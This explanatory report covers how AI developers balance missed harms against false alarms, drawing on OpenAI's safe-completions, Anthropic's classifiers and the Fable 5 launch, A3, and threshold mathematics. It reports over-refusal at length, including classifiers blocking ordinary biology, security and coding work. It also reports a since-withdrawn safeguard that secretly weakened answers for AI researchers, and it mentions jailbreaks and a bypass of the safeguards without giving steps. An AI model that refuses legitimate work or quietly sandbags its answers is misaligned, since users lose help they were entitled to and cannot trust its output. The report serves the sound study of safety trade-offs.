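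OpenAI used AI models both to reward answers in training and to grade them in the test, so GPT-5 might have learned to give answers that AI graders score highly. The researchers therefore also asked people, without showing them OpenAI's policy, to compare answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity.

| Model | Answers rated safe | Comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
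| Smaller model, safe-completion training | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The reviewers' judgements agree with the automatic grades. In the smaller models, safe-completion training cut the share of answers that the reviewers considered clearly unsafe by a third. However, the researchers recruited the reviewers for their record on general office and professional tasks, so they may not recognise a dangerous detail in a biology answer.

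Partial help can still leave a legitimate user without what they need. On the neutrally worded fireworks question, GPT-5 withheld all the figures, pointed to safety standards and the manufacturer's data, and offered to draft a list of questions for suppliers. o3's answer would have been more useful to a licensed technician. In this example, OpenAI removed a possible miss by accepting a possible false alarm, though a milder one than a bare refusal.

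OpenAI said in *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a summary for general readers, that it planned to continue this line of research. Other researchers have separated the content of a refusal from the decision to refuse. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model's internal activity towards explanations and constructive alternatives while trying not to change which requests the model refuses. If that works, both error rates stay the same and each false alarm harms the user less.

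### Constitutional Classifiers

OpenAI's method trains the model that writes the answer. Anthropic also trains its models to refuse, but it adds separate classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and can stop the main model from responding. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes the first version. Anthropic wrote a "constitution", in this case a set of rules about what to allow and block, and used it to generate training examples. For example, the rules permitted help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly restricted chemicals.

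Anthropic reports that these classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations. That is about 19 conversations, so the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 points. Running the classifiers raised computing costs by 23.7%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later, two-stage version. A probe, a very simple classifier, reads the main model's internal activity on every exchange and escalates suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The stronger classifier reads the request and the answer together, which gives it more evidence than reading either alone.

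The probe can have a low threshold because its false alarms use some computation but don't inconvenience the user. If it flags 5% of harmless exchanges and the second stage wrongly blocks 1% of those, the user sees a false alarm in only 0.05% of harmless exchanges. But a harmful exchange gets through if either stage passes it, so the probe must miss very little.

Anthropic reports that the new system refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic. That rate is 87% lower than the first version's, though the two rates come from different models and traffic. Testers made 198,000 attempts to defeat the new system and found one high-risk vulnerability, the lowest rate for any version Anthropic had tested. Missed problems and false alarms both appear to have fallen, so the system probably became better at distinguishing harmful queries from harmless ones. The extra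 computation it needs also fell, to about 1%.

*Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that Anthropic has since used a similar arrangement for Claude Opus 5, with a probe that screens every request for cybersecurity risks. But the 0.05% figure comes from classifiers for a narrow range of weapons-related content. For Fable 5, Anthropic had to cover whole fields in which most of the work is legitimate.

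### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, together with Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same model with fewer safeguards. Fable's classifiers checked requests for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Fable's outputs). When they flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead.

Anthropic's apps switched to Opus automatically and told the user, according to the models' system card (Anthropic, 2026). The API, which developers use to connect their own software, blocked the request by default and returned a reason, but developers could choose to have Opus answer instead.

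Anthropic set a low threshold for flagging requests. Its head of product management, Dianne Penn, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" and that some legitimate science and security work would go to Opus, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. It gives the blood-pressure drug captopril as an example of why harmless and harmful requests are hard to tell apart. Scientists developed the drug by isolating toxic components of snake venom, and a request for help with such work could look much like a request for help with a poison.

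Security specialists soon complained about Fable's safeguards, SC Media reported. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive security research at IBM, said Fable rejected anything even remotely related to security, including reading a blog post. Matt Suiche said that asking it to write secure code set off the safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

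Complaints don't show how often a classifier errs. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, gave 120 harmless exam questions to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Opus answered all 120, while Fable's safeguards blocked 43.

| Subject | Questions blocked |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
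| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

One blocked question was about natural selection in giraffes. The test describes the biology result as a misfire, but the result fits Anthropic's account of a classifier that blocked nearly the whole subject. Such a classifier can recognise biology very well and still be unable to tell harmful questions from harmless ones. With so few questions, the difference between school biology and virology could be due to chance. The computer security questions tested knowledge, so the zero result doesn't contradict complaints from people who wanted practical help.

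Another safeguard, aimed at people building advanced language models, drew a different kind of complaint. Anthropic had stated in the system card that Fable would limit its effectiveness on requests related to this work without telling the user. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes the company's apology to WIRED: "We made the wrong tradeoff". By June 11, Anthropic had replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus.

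A false alarm is worse when the user can't see it. A researcher who gets a deliberately weakened answer may take it for the model's best work and build on it. They also have no reason to try another model or report the error, so the developer doesn't get information it needs to correct the classifier.

### A share of sessions is not a false-alarm rate

At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, so fewer than 5% of sessions can have contained a false alarm. The figure doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless requests that trigger the safeguards.

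The 5% includes correct flags as well as false alarms. It is also an average across people who use the model for very different things. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 harmless sessions, the classifiers might flag 27 of the 30 that involve biology and five of the other 970. Only 3.2% of all sessions would be flagged, but 90% of the biology sessions would have a false alarm.

The share of sessions with a false alarm also depends on how long the sessions are. If the classifiers wrongly flag one harmless request in a thousand, independently each time, about 1% of ten-request sessions will contain a false alarm, and about 5% of fifty-request sessions, even though the classifiers are equally accurate in both cases. So we can't conclude that Fable's classifiers were a hundred times worse than the earlier ones, because the earlier 0.05% figure counts queries and the new one counts sessions.

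The classifiers' average false-alarm rate would be much lower in ordinary use than the 36% on the exam questions, because more than half of those questions came from subjects close to their targets. But the classifiers would still block nearly all of biology students' questions.

### Retuning the classifiers

On June 12, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone. Fable returned on July 1 with an additional classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the classifier also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

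In the announcement, Anthropic explains the low threshold as a "safety margin". It sets its classifiers to flag some requests it believes are probably harmless so that they catch more harmful ones, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In a later post, Anthropic lists secure coding, debugging and fixing known vulnerabilities among the uses it doesn't intend to block. Flags on such work, including the one Suiche described, are therefore false alarms by the company's own standard.

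Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* shows how the additional false alarms affected ordinary software work. On the company's own software engineering test, Fable 5's score fell from about 65% in June to 54.8% after its return. Nearly all the loss came from tasks in diagnosing faults from a running system's data, where the score fell from 69.7% to 50.3%. The score for connecting software systems fell by only two points, and the score on a separate test of professional office work barely changed. Mercor attributes the drop to the new classifier, but it doesn't report how many tasks went to Opus.

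Anthropic then worked on the biology classifier. It rewrote the constitution with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, consulted experts, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. On August 7, Anthropic said these changes had led to about 85% fewer biology-related switches to the weaker model, which was by then Opus 5. Users could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork without being switched, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus.

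Anthropic says the classifier became better at telling harmless questions from dual-use ones. This is plausible, because the original classifier blocked nearly everything in the field, and the new training data included distinctions it hadn't made. But raising the threshold could also produce an 85% fall in flags. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give the miss rate before and after, so we can't tell how much of the fall came from better discrimination.

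Fable 5.1 followed on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Code users could expect about 60% fewer interruptions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards. Some of the reduction came from a rule change, since Anthropic now allowed Fable to search for software vulnerabilities, but not to write programs that exploit them. In July, the company had classed searching for vulnerabilities that other models can't easily find as high-risk and intended to block it. A flag on such a request that would have been correct in July would therefore have counted as a false alarm in September, even if the classifier hadn't changed. The announcement also describes the reduction as 60% fewer false positives, which isn't the same as 60% fewer interruptions if some of the earlier interruptions were correct.

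### What an error still costs

Mercor's results can be used to estimate roughly how much less users lose when a flagged request goes to Opus instead of being refused. In June, Fable 5 solved about 65% of the software tasks, and Opus 4.8 solves 45%. If the classifiers had flagged every task, users would have lost all 65 percentage points with refusals and about 20 with the switch to Opus. For this kind of work, Anthropic could therefore raise about three times as many false alarms before users lost as much as they would from refusals. This makes a low threshold easier to justify, but users lose some of the benefit if the developer responds by flagging more requests.

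Safeguards still reduce Fable 5.1's performance. In Anthropic's tests with the public safeguards switched on, it scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks. Mythos 5.1, the same model with more permissive safeguards, scored 60.9%. Some of the five-point gap may come from tasks that the classifiers are meant to redirect.

A flag can do more harm in automated work. In the exam-question test, which ran Fable through a command-line tool, a flag produced an error message instead of an answer from Opus. According to the test's report, one such error can halt a larger job in which several agents depend on each other. Even when a request does reach Opus, Opus may refuse it too. In *BioFirewall* (2026), where models screened biological sequences for hazards, Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 6.6% of the benign sequences and 76.4% of the toxins. Because screening is protective work,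 even the refusals on toxins could hinder legitimate users.

A developer can also lose customers because of false alarms. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that directs requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

Switching models doesn't reduce the harm when the classifiers miss a dangerous request. If Fable doesn't refuse the request either, the user gets help from its full capabilities. Anthropic argues that the safety margin limits the damage, because a request that only just gets past the classifiers is probably one of the harmless ones in the margin. It says the Amazon report was such a case, exposing only routine defensive work that weaker models could also do. The government still considered the report serious enough to restrict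 the model. Anthropic also keeps data from Fable users for 30 days to find misuse that the classifiers missed and to identify false alarms. At launch this applied to all users, so even people who never triggered a classifier gave up some privacy.

GPT-5's training does more to reduce the harm from misses, since its unsafe answers tend to contain less usable detail. This design is probably better for dual-use questions, because the model can withhold one dangerous step and still help with the rest. Anthropic's classifiers send the whole request to Opus, but Opus may still give a legitimate user a complete answer, and GPT-5 has no fallback model. A developer could combine the two methods by training both the main model and the fallback model to give safe partial answers.

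### Trusted access

Even a very good classifier raises some false alarms, because a hired security tester and a criminal can send exactly the same request to break into a system. The difference is who is asking and whether the system's owner has agreed. A trusted-access programme checks this outside the conversation, which gives the developer evidence that the text doesn't contain.

Suppose the classifiers block 1,000 such requests, of which 20 are malicious and 980 are false alarms. If verified professionals sent half of the legitimate requests and none of the malicious ones, exempting them would remove 490 false alarms without adding a miss. If one malicious user got through verification and sent one of the 20 malicious requests, the exemption would also add one miss. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm the request could do.

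Anthropic runs two such programmes. The Cyber Verification Program gives security professionals access to some Opus and Sonnet models with fewer cybersecurity restrictions, and the company plans to add Mythos models. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for professional research, but keeps the restrictions in other fields. Those restrictions limit the damage if a verified biologist is malicious or loses control of an account, because the account doesn't unlock help with hacking.

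These programmes help only the people they admit. In September 2026, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, and the life sciences programme had just enrolled its first participants. Students, independent researchers and most foreign laboratories still had to use the public model. The checks also have to be thorough, because the model can't be relied on to stop misuse by people who pass them. Anthropic reports in the Mythos 5.1 system card that the model is somewhat more likely than Opus 5 to cooperate with misuse and to accept claims of authorisation that it can't verify.

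## How developers can set the balance

A developer who knows how well a model distinguishes real problems from harmless cases still has to decide how readily the model should object. The best threshold depends on how common real problems are and how much harm a missed problem or a false alarm does.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that an item is a real problem, given everything the model can see. Let C_F be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss, and suppose that correct decisions cost nothing. Objecting has an expected cost of (1 − p)C_F, and letting the item pass has an expected cost of pC_M. Objecting is cheaper when pC_M is larger than (1 − p)C_F, which rearranges to

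p > C_F / (C_F + C_M)

The probability above which the model should object depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the model should object when a problem is more likely than not. If a miss is nine times as bad, it should object when the probability of a problem is above 10%. OpenAI's formula for code comments is the same rule in different symbols. A false alarm loses V + A and a miss loses S − V, which add up to S + A, so the model should comment when the probability of a problem is above (V + A)/(S + A).

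In the million-request example, the lower threshold beats the original one only if a miss costs more than 999 times as much as a false alarm. At exactly that ratio, the errors at either threshold cost as much as 59,940 false alarms. But a threshold between the two does better. If the two distributions are normal with equal spread, the cheapest threshold is

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − b)/b) × (C_F/C_M)]

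where b is the base rate and ln is the natural logarithm. With one harmful request in 1,000 and a cost ratio of 999, the expression in square brackets equals 1, so c is 0. The system then misses about 2.4% of the harmful requests and refuses about 2.4% of the harmless ones, at a total cost of about 47,000 false alarms. The original threshold would be the cheapest at a cost ratio of about 260, and the lower one at about 3,900.

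Precision, the share of refusals that are correct, is a poor guide for setting the threshold because it averages over all refusals. The original system's precision is 8.7%, but the least suspicious requests it refuses have only a 0.4% chance of being harmful. A developer deciding whether to raise the threshold slightly should look at those requests, because they are the ones the system would stop refusing.

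The rule also works only if the probabilities are realistic, and many models are overconfident. Even a well-calibrated classifier will overestimate the chance of harm if harmful requests were more common in its training data than they are in use. Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests gives a new request a 90% chance of being harmful, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful in practice, the developer has to divide those odds by 999, which lowers the probability to about 0.9%.

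### Who bears the costs

When a model refuses a harmless request, the user goes without help and the developer may lose the user. When it answers a harmful one, the victim is usually somebody else, and the developer suffers only if the answer leads to a lawsuit, bad publicity or government action. When the model fails to correct a user's mistake or rejects a user's valid correction, the person harmed is usually the user.

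Developers may therefore choose a different threshold from the one that would be best for everyone. Suppose a harmful answer does as much damage as 1,000 wrongful refusals, so the model should refuse when the probability of harm exceeds about 0.1%. A developer that bears a tenth of the damage from harmful answers and half the damage from wrongful refusals would treat a harmful answer as 200 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. It would set the threshold at about 0.5%, and its model would refuse too rarely. A developer that expects to bear all the damage from harmful answers, but only a tenth of the damage from wrongful refusals, would use a ratio of 10,000 and a threshold of 0.01%, and its model would refuse too often.

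Competition for customers encourages a company to refuse less, but governments can push it to refuse more. The US government restricted Fable 5 after learning of a way past its safeguards, while users whose harmless requests Fable blocked could only complain or leave. Users also disagree about the right balance. A biology student gets far more false alarms from a biology classifier than a novelist does, and may accept a higher risk of misuse to avoid them.

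A developer can recognise who is harmed by each kind of error and still set a threshold that doesn't reflect it. Karimi-Malekabadi, Razavi and Powers (2025), in *Scaling Item-to-Standard Alignment with Large Language Models*, used models to find school test questions labelled with the wrong skill. They note that missing such a question can harm a student's learning, while a false alarm only takes a sound question out of use until someone reviews it. That is a reason to flag questions readily, but their prompt told the models not to call a question misaligned without clear evidence, which encourages the opposite. In a preliminary test on second-grade maths, GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, missed 11% of the mislabelled questions and wrongly flagged 2% of the others.

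### Capping one error

Developers often can't quantify the harm from either kind of error. They can instead set a maximum for one error rate and minimize the other within that limit, which statisticians call the Neyman–Pearson approach. In the million-request example, a developer who allows a miss rate of at most 5% would choose the original threshold, which has a false-alarm rate of 1%.

A developer can cap the miss rate without estimating how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but the cap implies an estimate. In this example, allowing 5% misses is the best choice only if a miss is about 260 times as bad as a false alarm. If harmful requests were ten times as common, the same cap would imply a ratio of about 26. A developer using a fixed ratio would lower the threshold as harmful requests became more common, while one using a cap would leave it unchanged.

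The cost rule suits work such as code review, where a team can measure most of the harm from errors in minutes of lost time. It is less useful for rare catastrophes. Estimates of the damage from an answer that helps someone start an epidemic might differ by a factor of a thousand. The resulting thresholds would differ by about as much, and all of them could be far below any probability a model can estimate reliably.

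A cap on misses is easier to test, although a strict cap takes a lot of testing. If a model misses none of n independent harmful requests, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n, so a developer would need about 3,000 such requests without a miss to support a cap of 0.1%. The developer also has to track false alarms, because a cap on misses alone would permit a classifier like Fable 5's first one for biology.

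If people review every flagged item, the system can flag only as many as they have time to review. The original system in the million-request example flags 10,940 requests. If the reviewers could handle only 5,000, the developer would have to raise the threshold until the false-alarm rate fell to about 0.41%, which would also lower the detection rate to about 91%. The reviewers would see 908 harmful requests and about 4,090 harmless ones, and 92 harmful requests would get through.

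### A3, with a cap on misses

Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, used a cap on misses in training. A3 (Automated Alignment Agent) is a system from Anthropic's fellowship programme that repairs an unwanted behaviour in a model with little human help. They tested A3 on sycophancy, political bias and "nesting jailbreaks", which combine several simple jailbreak techniques in one query.

A3 starts from a single example of the behaviour. An AI agent proposes categories of queries that might trigger it, each differing from an earlier category in at most two ways. For every category, the system generates 20 harmful queries and 20 benign counterparts without the harmful element. In a harmful sycophancy conversation, the user rejects a correct answer, while in the benign version the user rightly objects to a wrong one. Training against sycophancy can over-correct in the benign case. The agent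 is given both error rates for earlier categories before it proposes new ones. Ten rounds produce 50 to 60 categories, with more than 1,000 queries of each kind.

Another agent then fine-tunes the model with these targets:

- a miss rate below 5%
- a loss of at most 1% on tests of general capability
- the lowest false-alarm rate possible within those limits.

After each attempt, the agent looks at the results so far and changes the mixture of training data and settings such as the learning rate. It can add ordinary data to protect general ability, or give some categories more weight. Giving more weight to harmful queries should make the model quicker to object, and giving more to benign ones should have the opposite effect. Because each category has its own weight, the agent can also work on one type of confusion without making the model quicker or slower to object in every category.

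The table gives results for Qwen-2.5-7B. "New categories" are those that the system kept out of training and that differ clearly from the rest. The values of d′ and c are calculated from the published rates.

| Method | Test | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3 fine-tuning | Sycophancy, new categories | 5.3% | 1.1% | 3.91 | 0.34 |
| A3 choosing 20 examples for the prompt, no training | Sycophancy, new categories | 35% | 2.3% | 2.38 | 0.81 |
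| Fine-tuning on the worst failures | Nesting jailbreaks, new categories | 12.7% | 0.9% | 3.51 | 0.61 |
| Fine-tuning on the worst failures | Nesting jailbreaks, familiar categories | 19% | 8.3% | 2.26 | 0.25 |

On sycophancy, fine-tuning produced fewer misses and fewer false alarms than examples in the prompt, so it gave better discrimination. Its 5.3% miss rate is just over the 5% target. That rate was measured on the new categories, which make up a tenth of the data, or roughly 100 queries of each kind. It therefore represents about five misses, and the true rate could plausibly be from 2% to 12%. A developer who needs to stay below 5% on unfamiliar queries should aim for a lower rate during training.

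The baseline in the last two rows generated ten times as many prompts as it needed, kept the tenth that drew the worst responses, and trained on corrected answers. Its miss rate was above the 5% target on both tests. If its d′ stayed the same, lowering the threshold enough to bring misses down to 5% would have produced about 3% false alarms on the new categories, where its discrimination was good, and about 27% on the familiar ones. A cap on misses can therefore reject a model either for poor discrimination or for a threshold that a developer could easily move, and the miss rate alone doesn't show which.

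Zhang and colleagues also compared A3 with random mixtures in which harmful queries made up between 10% and 90% of the generated data, and report that A3 performed better. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reweighting, because A3 also tuned the training settings, while the random mixtures all used the same settings. An older dataset meant to reduce sycophancy raised Qwen's miss rate.

A3's improvements carried over to tests by other researchers. Qwen's sycophancy score fell from 68% to 42%, and its political neutrality score rose from 46% to 70%. Its scores on two tests of general knowledge and reasoning changed by less than the margin of error. Llama-3.1-8B was harder to repair. With the settings that worked for Qwen, its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test, fell from 46% to 12%. The agent responded by using ordinary data for 85% of the training, and misses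 fell by only a little over two points and false alarms by a little over six.

### Automated researchers and the checks they face

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 invent their own training methods for ten problems, including deception, jailbreaks and sycophancy. The agents tried to close as much as possible of the gap between the original model's scores and perfect scores on several safety benchmarks at once. The share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for sycophancy to 96% for exploiting flaws in a task's scoring.

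In the main experiments, the stated check for side effects covers general capability. It uses 300 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 200 grade-school maths problems from GSM8K and 200 prompts from IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. A method fails if the trained model's confidence interval on any test lies entirely below the original model's.

This check would catch a model that refuses maths problems, but not one that refuses to explain how to kill a Python process. A model can also lose about 11 points on a test and still pass. All ten winning methods lowered the IFEval score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the check rules out only a collapse in capability.

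Their appendices show that some experiments did measure false alarms. In a jailbreak experiment, each team of agents worked to improve a single benchmark, and a separate check rejected models that stopped answering harmless prompts.

| Benchmark | Gap closed by accepted methods | Gap closed by methods rejected for over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.6% | 80.1% |
| StrongREJECT | 43.1% | 95.2% |

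The developer required models to answer at least 58% of the harmless prompts, and some rejected models answered as few as 6%. Without that minimum, the developer would have chosen a model that refused almost everything.

The researchers also ran two week-long experiments on larger models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters. An auditing program called Petri held 548 adversarial conversations with each trained model and scored ten kinds of failure. A method could pass only if it did not measurably increase over-refusal compared with the original model. These agents had to reduce misses without increasing false alarms, whereas A3 caps misses and minimises false alarms.

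Over-refusal was a factor in 69 of the 73 rejections for the smaller model and 84 of the 90 for the larger. The highest-scoring method for the smaller model reached 48.0 on the combined safety measure but failed the over-refusal check. The best method that passed reached 21.6. The agents therefore found their largest gains in models that refused more. A lower threshold for refusing may not explain the whole difference, because the rejected model may also have been better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

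Even this check has weaknesses. On a scale from 1 (none) to 10, Chen and colleagues rated over-refusal in the same adversarial conversations rather than on separate harmless prompts. The smaller model's limit was 1.024, so there was almost no over-refusal to begin with, and conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour may contain few chances for it. The winning model's average of 1.047 was slightly over the limit, but it passed because its confidence interval just reached the limit. With hundreds of attempts, some models will pass such a check by luck.

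The other problems in the main experiments have no separate false-alarm rate. But more than half of the methods included a safeguard in the training data, using matched pairs that differ in one respect, such as whether a statement planted in the prompt is true. The winning method for deception taught the model to correct false statements and continue from true ones, so that it wouldn't learn to contradict everything.

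### Resetting the threshold after training

Training can change a model's scores, so a threshold that suits the model before training may not suit it afterwards. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a simulated robot arm that pushes a cube past a fragile object. A small language model reads a description of the scene and gives a probability to each of 12 outcomes, nine of which are hazards such as hitting the object. The robot pushes the cube if the total probability of a hazard is at or below a threshold.

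In the main test, the penalty for a hazard is three times the reward for a successful push. If success and hazard were the only outcomes, the cost rule would set the threshold at 1/(1 + 3), or 25%. The researchers chose 23% using a few test scenes.

They then trained the model further on comparisons. A judge looked at two possible outcomes and picked the one closer to what had happened. The Bradley–Terry formula, which developers also use to learn from people's preferences between responses, turns each choice into a training signal:

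loss = −log[p(winner) / (p(winner) + p(loser))]

The judge was always truthful, but an outcome that never occurs can still be closer to the real one than the alternative is. Such outcomes therefore win some comparisons, and training gives them some probability. About 40 percentage points of the model's probability moved to outcomes that never occurred in the scene concerned, many of them hazards. In one scene, the true probability of a hazard was 20%, but the trained model estimated it at 36.7%, so the robot would reject a push that it should have made.

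The next table shows the effect of keeping the old threshold. The error rates are shares of all pushes. Utility is the average number of points per decision, with 100 points for a success and −300 for a hazard.

| Model | Wrongly rejected | Wrongly allowed | Utility, old threshold | Utility, new threshold | New threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 1.7% | 3.7% | 13.2 | 13.2 | 23% |
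| Bradley–Terry, first run | 12.8% | 0% | 10.3 | 13.4 | 46% |
| Bradley–Terry, second run | 13.2% | 0% | 10.3 | 13.1 | 42% |
| Trained on its own predictions | 5.9% | 3.3% | 12.0 | 13.5 | 31% |

Raising the threshold to between 42% and 46% recovered the lost utility, because the model still ranked the scenes by risk about as well as before. But it became worse at choosing among several pushes in the same scene, which a new threshold can't fix. In the control (last row), the model had nothing to learn, and its wrongful rejections still more than tripled. Developers should therefore recheck the threshold even after training they don't expect to affect it.

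Shi and colleagues also trained a comparison model on the same judgements, using a method that accounts for how the judge decides. With the old penalty ratio and threshold, this model scored 3.2 points more per decision than the Bradley–Terry model. When a hazard lost nine times as many points as a success gained, the Bradley–Terry model scored 5.1 to 6.0 points more, because the comparison model wrongly allowed over 7% of pushes. The Bradley–Terry model's distorted probabilities had accidentally made the robot more cautious, which helped under the heavier penalty. With 16 times as many judgements, that advantage was no longer consistent.

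These results come from one small model in a simulation. Many of the added hazards were physically impossible, and when the researchers excluded impossible outcomes, the average loss of utility fell below one point. Other kinds of training may move a threshold less, or in the opposite direction.

Resetting a threshold requires cases with known answers, which are expensive to collect. The developer can then change a classifier's threshold directly. An assistant has no visible threshold for refusing, but the developer can adjust the system prompt or the mix of training data and measure the rates of missed problems and false alarms again.

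### A worked procedure

A developer deciding whether to release a new version of an assistant first needs a test built from matched pairs, in which a harmful request and a harmless one share a subject and much of their wording. Some pairs should come from categories absent from the training data. The developer also needs a sample of ordinary requests, because matched pairs are harder than most of what users ask. The developer sets the threshold on one part of the test and measures the final error rates on another, because a threshold chosen to just meet a target on one set will often miss it on the next.

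Suppose the final test has 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests.

| Version | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 9.0% ± 1.8 | 3.0% ± 1.1 | 3.22 | 0.27 |
| New | 5.0% ± 1.4 | 6.0% ± 1.5 | 3.20 | −0.05 |

The margins are 95% intervals, in percentage points, calculated as if the requests were independent. The difference in d′ is −0.02, with a margin of about 0.26. The new version objects more readily, but there is no sign that it is better at telling requests with problems from those without.

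To confirm this, the developer compares the versions at the same false-alarm rate. If the new version's threshold rose until it refused 3% of harmless requests, it would catch about 90.6% of the harmful ones, compared with 91% for the old version. With graded scores, such as the probability of refusing, the developer can move the threshold and count the refusals instead of relying on the normal curve. The comparison should use a false-alarm rate close to the one planned for release, because which model is better can depend on the rate, as Chegini and colleagues found.

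The new version may still be the better choice if the old threshold was too high. If 0.5% of requests are harmful, then in every million requests it would catch 200 more harmful ones and refuse 29,850 more harmless ones, or about 149 wrongful refusals for each extra catch. The developer should release it at this threshold only if a harmful answer does more damage than 149 wrongful refusals. If the developer published that number and both error rates, users and regulators could judge whether they agree with the tradeoff.

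Reviewers can take some of the doubtful cases. If an item has probability p of being harmful, a miss costs C_M and a false alarm costs C_F, then the best decision without review has an expected cost of pC_M or (1 − p)C_F, whichever is smaller. A review is worthwhile if it costs less than that and the reviewer decides correctly. The expected cost is highest at the threshold, p = C_F/(C_F + C_M), so when capacity is short, reviewers should see the items closest to it. These are not always the items on which the model is least confident. If a miss costs nine times as much as a false alarm, the threshold is 10%. Reviewing an item with a 10% chance of harm then avoids an expected cost of 0.9 false alarms, while reviewing one with a 50% chance avoids only 0.5.

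People can't review a live conversation fast enough to answer the user, so a stronger model often has to do it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, reports that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, now checks the traffic first with a probe that uses little compute. The developer has to set the probe's threshold so that the next stage can handle the traffic it passes on, and has to test the stages together.

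After release, the developer checks samples of real traffic. False alarms are easy to estimate. In the million-request example, the original system refuses 10,940 requests, and more than nine in ten of these are harmless, so checking even 200 of them would show that the false-alarm rate is close to 1%. Misses are much harder to find, since only about one in 20,000 of the requests that the system answers is harmful. A reviewer who read 1,000 answered requests at random would have about a 5% chance of finding even one miss. The developer can instead check mainly requests just below the threshold, weighting the results to correct for the uneven sampling, and regularly send known harmful requests through the live system. If attackers change their wording or harmful requests become more common, the developer should measure both rates again and choose a new threshold.
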